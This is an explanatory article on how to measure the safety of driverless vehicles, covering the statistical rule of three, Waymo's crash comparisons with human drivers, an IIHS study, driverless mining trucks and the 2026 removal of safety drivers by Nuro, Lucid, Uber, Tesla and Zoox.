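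Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied this calculation to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The US regulator's estimate for 2024 is higher, at about 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles. For any other year, the required distance in miles is 300 million divided by the number of deaths per 100 million miles.

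If one death occurs in *n* miles, the upper limit on the death rate is about 4.7/*n*, so the required distance rises from 275 million miles to roughly 435 million. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes even more driving than showing that it is below the human rate. It requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Measuring the rate of less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles. The first three rows below use Waymo's figures for human drivers on the streets where it operates, and the last row uses the 2013 national death rate.

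| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without an event needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A team can learn about minor injuries quickly, but it should not assume that deaths fall in proportion to minor injuries. A system might prevent thousands of low-speed bumps and still fail to recognise somebody lying in the road.

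For a supervised fleet, the rule gives an upper limit only for the combined injury rate of vehicle and supervisor. If van B and its supervisor work for a million hours without an injury, their combined rate is at most three per million hours. If the supervisor misses 1% of demands, the limit for the van alone is 100 times higher, or 300 per million hours. If the team does not know what share the supervisor misses, it cannot set a limit for the van alone, however many supervised hours it records.

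The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Miles driven before a software update may not count as evidence about the function it changed, so a company that updates its software every month may never collect 275 million miles with one version.

### Waymo's driverless miles

Rescues from the driver's seat can't improve the safety record of miles driven without a supervisor, although remote staff still help. Waymo had driven 271.3 million such miles by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever caused them, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from police reports for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of roads, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

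These are the main types of crash in which somebody reported an injury:

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
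| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, about 183 instead of 1,024. It had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, about three instead of 58.

Three crashes are enough to estimate a range for the reduction. The exact 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%. For all injury crashes, the same method gives 79% to 85%. These ranges account for chance but not for errors in the figures for human drivers. The methods come from peer-reviewed studies, the most recent of which covered 56.7 million miles.

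The IIHS study supports the general result with different methods. Teoh and colleagues began with 977 incidents that robotaxi companies had reported to the federal government and excluded about a quarter, for example because the car was on private property or a person had been driving it. They then read the descriptions of the rest and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. If a supervisor switched off the automation to avoid an imminent crash but the car crashed anyway, they still counted the automation as driving. This rule prevents a company from blaming its supervisors for its software's failures, but the count still omits crashes that supervisors prevented.

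Only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a 95% range of roughly 60% to 76% based on 64 crashes. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle and 40% less likely to be hit from behind, so most of their remaining rear-end crashes probably began with the other driver.

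Carrier Management gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. Unlike Waymo, the IIHS did not weight its figures for human drivers towards the streets where Waymo's cars drove most. This may partly explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco, if those cars spent more of their time on busy streets than the average driver there did.

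### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that average human driving is too low a standard because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that its study measures the change from current conditions, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A somewhat stricter test compares Waymo's insurance claims with those of people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims and 86% fewer property-damage claims than those drivers.

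The most useful comparison for judging the effect of removing a supervisor would be between driverless Waymo cars and the same cars with a trained supervisor on board. None of these studies can rule out the possibility that a driverless car is much safer than an average driver but more dangerous than it was under supervision.

The human injury figures also include a correction for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by almost half. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo applies no correction to crashes in which an airbag deployed, and its rate for those is also 82% lower.

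Some of the cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt, but this cannot explain most of the difference. The injury figures include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anybody is on board.

Critics have a stronger case that the results apply only to limited conditions. Quartz (2026) reports the criticism that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. The comparison combines many software versions, but more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, which limits the effect of older versions.

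Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not yet driven enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The automation is very unlikely to have caused that death, but a count that ignores fault has to include it because the human figures include similar cases.

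Comparisons are also misleading when the units differ. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so an assessor who compared its crash rate with the 1.9 figure would make the robotaxis look far worse than they are.

Waymo's results are not evidence about other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types, which is possible for every company that reports crashes to the federal government. This method cannot show whether a fleet is safe. For example, rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected with human drivers, yet Waymo has about half as many rear-end crashes per mile as human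 drivers do.

### Driverless trucks in mines

Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks for longer than any robotaxi service has existed, and their suppliers advertise excellent safety records. Caterpillar, for example, has reported billions of tonnes hauled with no lost-time injury attributed to its system.

Tonnes are a poor measure of exposure, because a truck on a short route can move more rock per hour than one on a long route while meeting fewer vehicles. An assessor needs the operating hours or distance to apply the rule of three. In 2014 a driverless truck collided with a crewed water cart at a mine in Western Australia, and whether such a crash is "attributed" to the system depends on who decides the cause. Waymo avoids this judgement by counting every crash.

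A fair comparison would be between crewed trucks and the driverless trucks that replaced them in the same mine, under the same rules about who may enter. Mines usually restrict access when they introduce driverless trucks, so a fall in injuries may come as much from keeping people away as from better driving. The workers still benefit, but a company cannot expect the same result on a road open to everybody.

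### Taking the driver out in 2026

On 24 November 2026, the software company Nuro, the carmaker Lucid and Uber announced that they had begun testing Lucid Gravity robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that more than 100 of the cars had already driven with supervisors in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston. Nuro had also run large-scale simulations and driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas, which included encounters with pedestrians and drivers who ignored the right of way (Faisal, 2026, *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*).

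The companies are staging the release by place and by passenger. California's permit covers two counties and allows speeds of up to 45 mph, day or night, according to Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis*. Testing starts in four cities south of San Francisco. Employees will ride first, and the companies plan to admit the public in the first quarter of 2027; their original target was the end of 2026. The cars in Houston still have supervisors, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

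Kothari reports that all the cars in the driverless phase have upgraded hardware and software. The upgrades may well make them safer, but supervised miles driven before the upgrades are weaker evidence of how these cars will perform without a supervisor. An assessor would want to know how many miles the upgraded cars drove under supervision, and whether Nuro replayed the earlier interventions with the new software.

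The companies can also use the employee phase to check their prediction before the public rides. Suppose a company predicts two minor contacts per million miles from replays of its supervised trials. If the first million driverless miles bring eight, the company should assume that its replays missed something, because the probability of eight or more would be only about one in 1,000 if the prediction were right. The test works only if, before seeing the results, the company writes down its prediction and the number of contacts at which it would put the supervisors back.

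Tesla has removed its supervisors more gradually. Its Austin service opened in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 the company began running some cars without one. Kothari describes "a few" unsupervised cars in Austin, where the rules are much looser than in California, and reports that Tesla had not applied for a driverless permit there. A single crash rate for a mixed fleet would be almost meaningless, because the supervised miles could hide a poor result from the few unsupervised cars. An assessor needs separate crash and mileage figures for each group.

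Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and US regulators have exempted it from some vehicle standards that assume a human driver. Zoox has tested its software with supervisors in converted Toyota Highlanders, so its supervised evidence comes from a vehicle with different brakes, dimensions and sensor positions. Zoox has to show that each result also holds for the robotaxi, for example by repeating the braking tests on a track.

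If driverless results are worse than expected, Nuro can put a supervisor back behind the wheel the next morning. Zoox cannot do this in its purpose-built vehicle. Zoox can lower the speed, shrink the service area or stop the service, so its safety plan has to specify which result would trigger each step.
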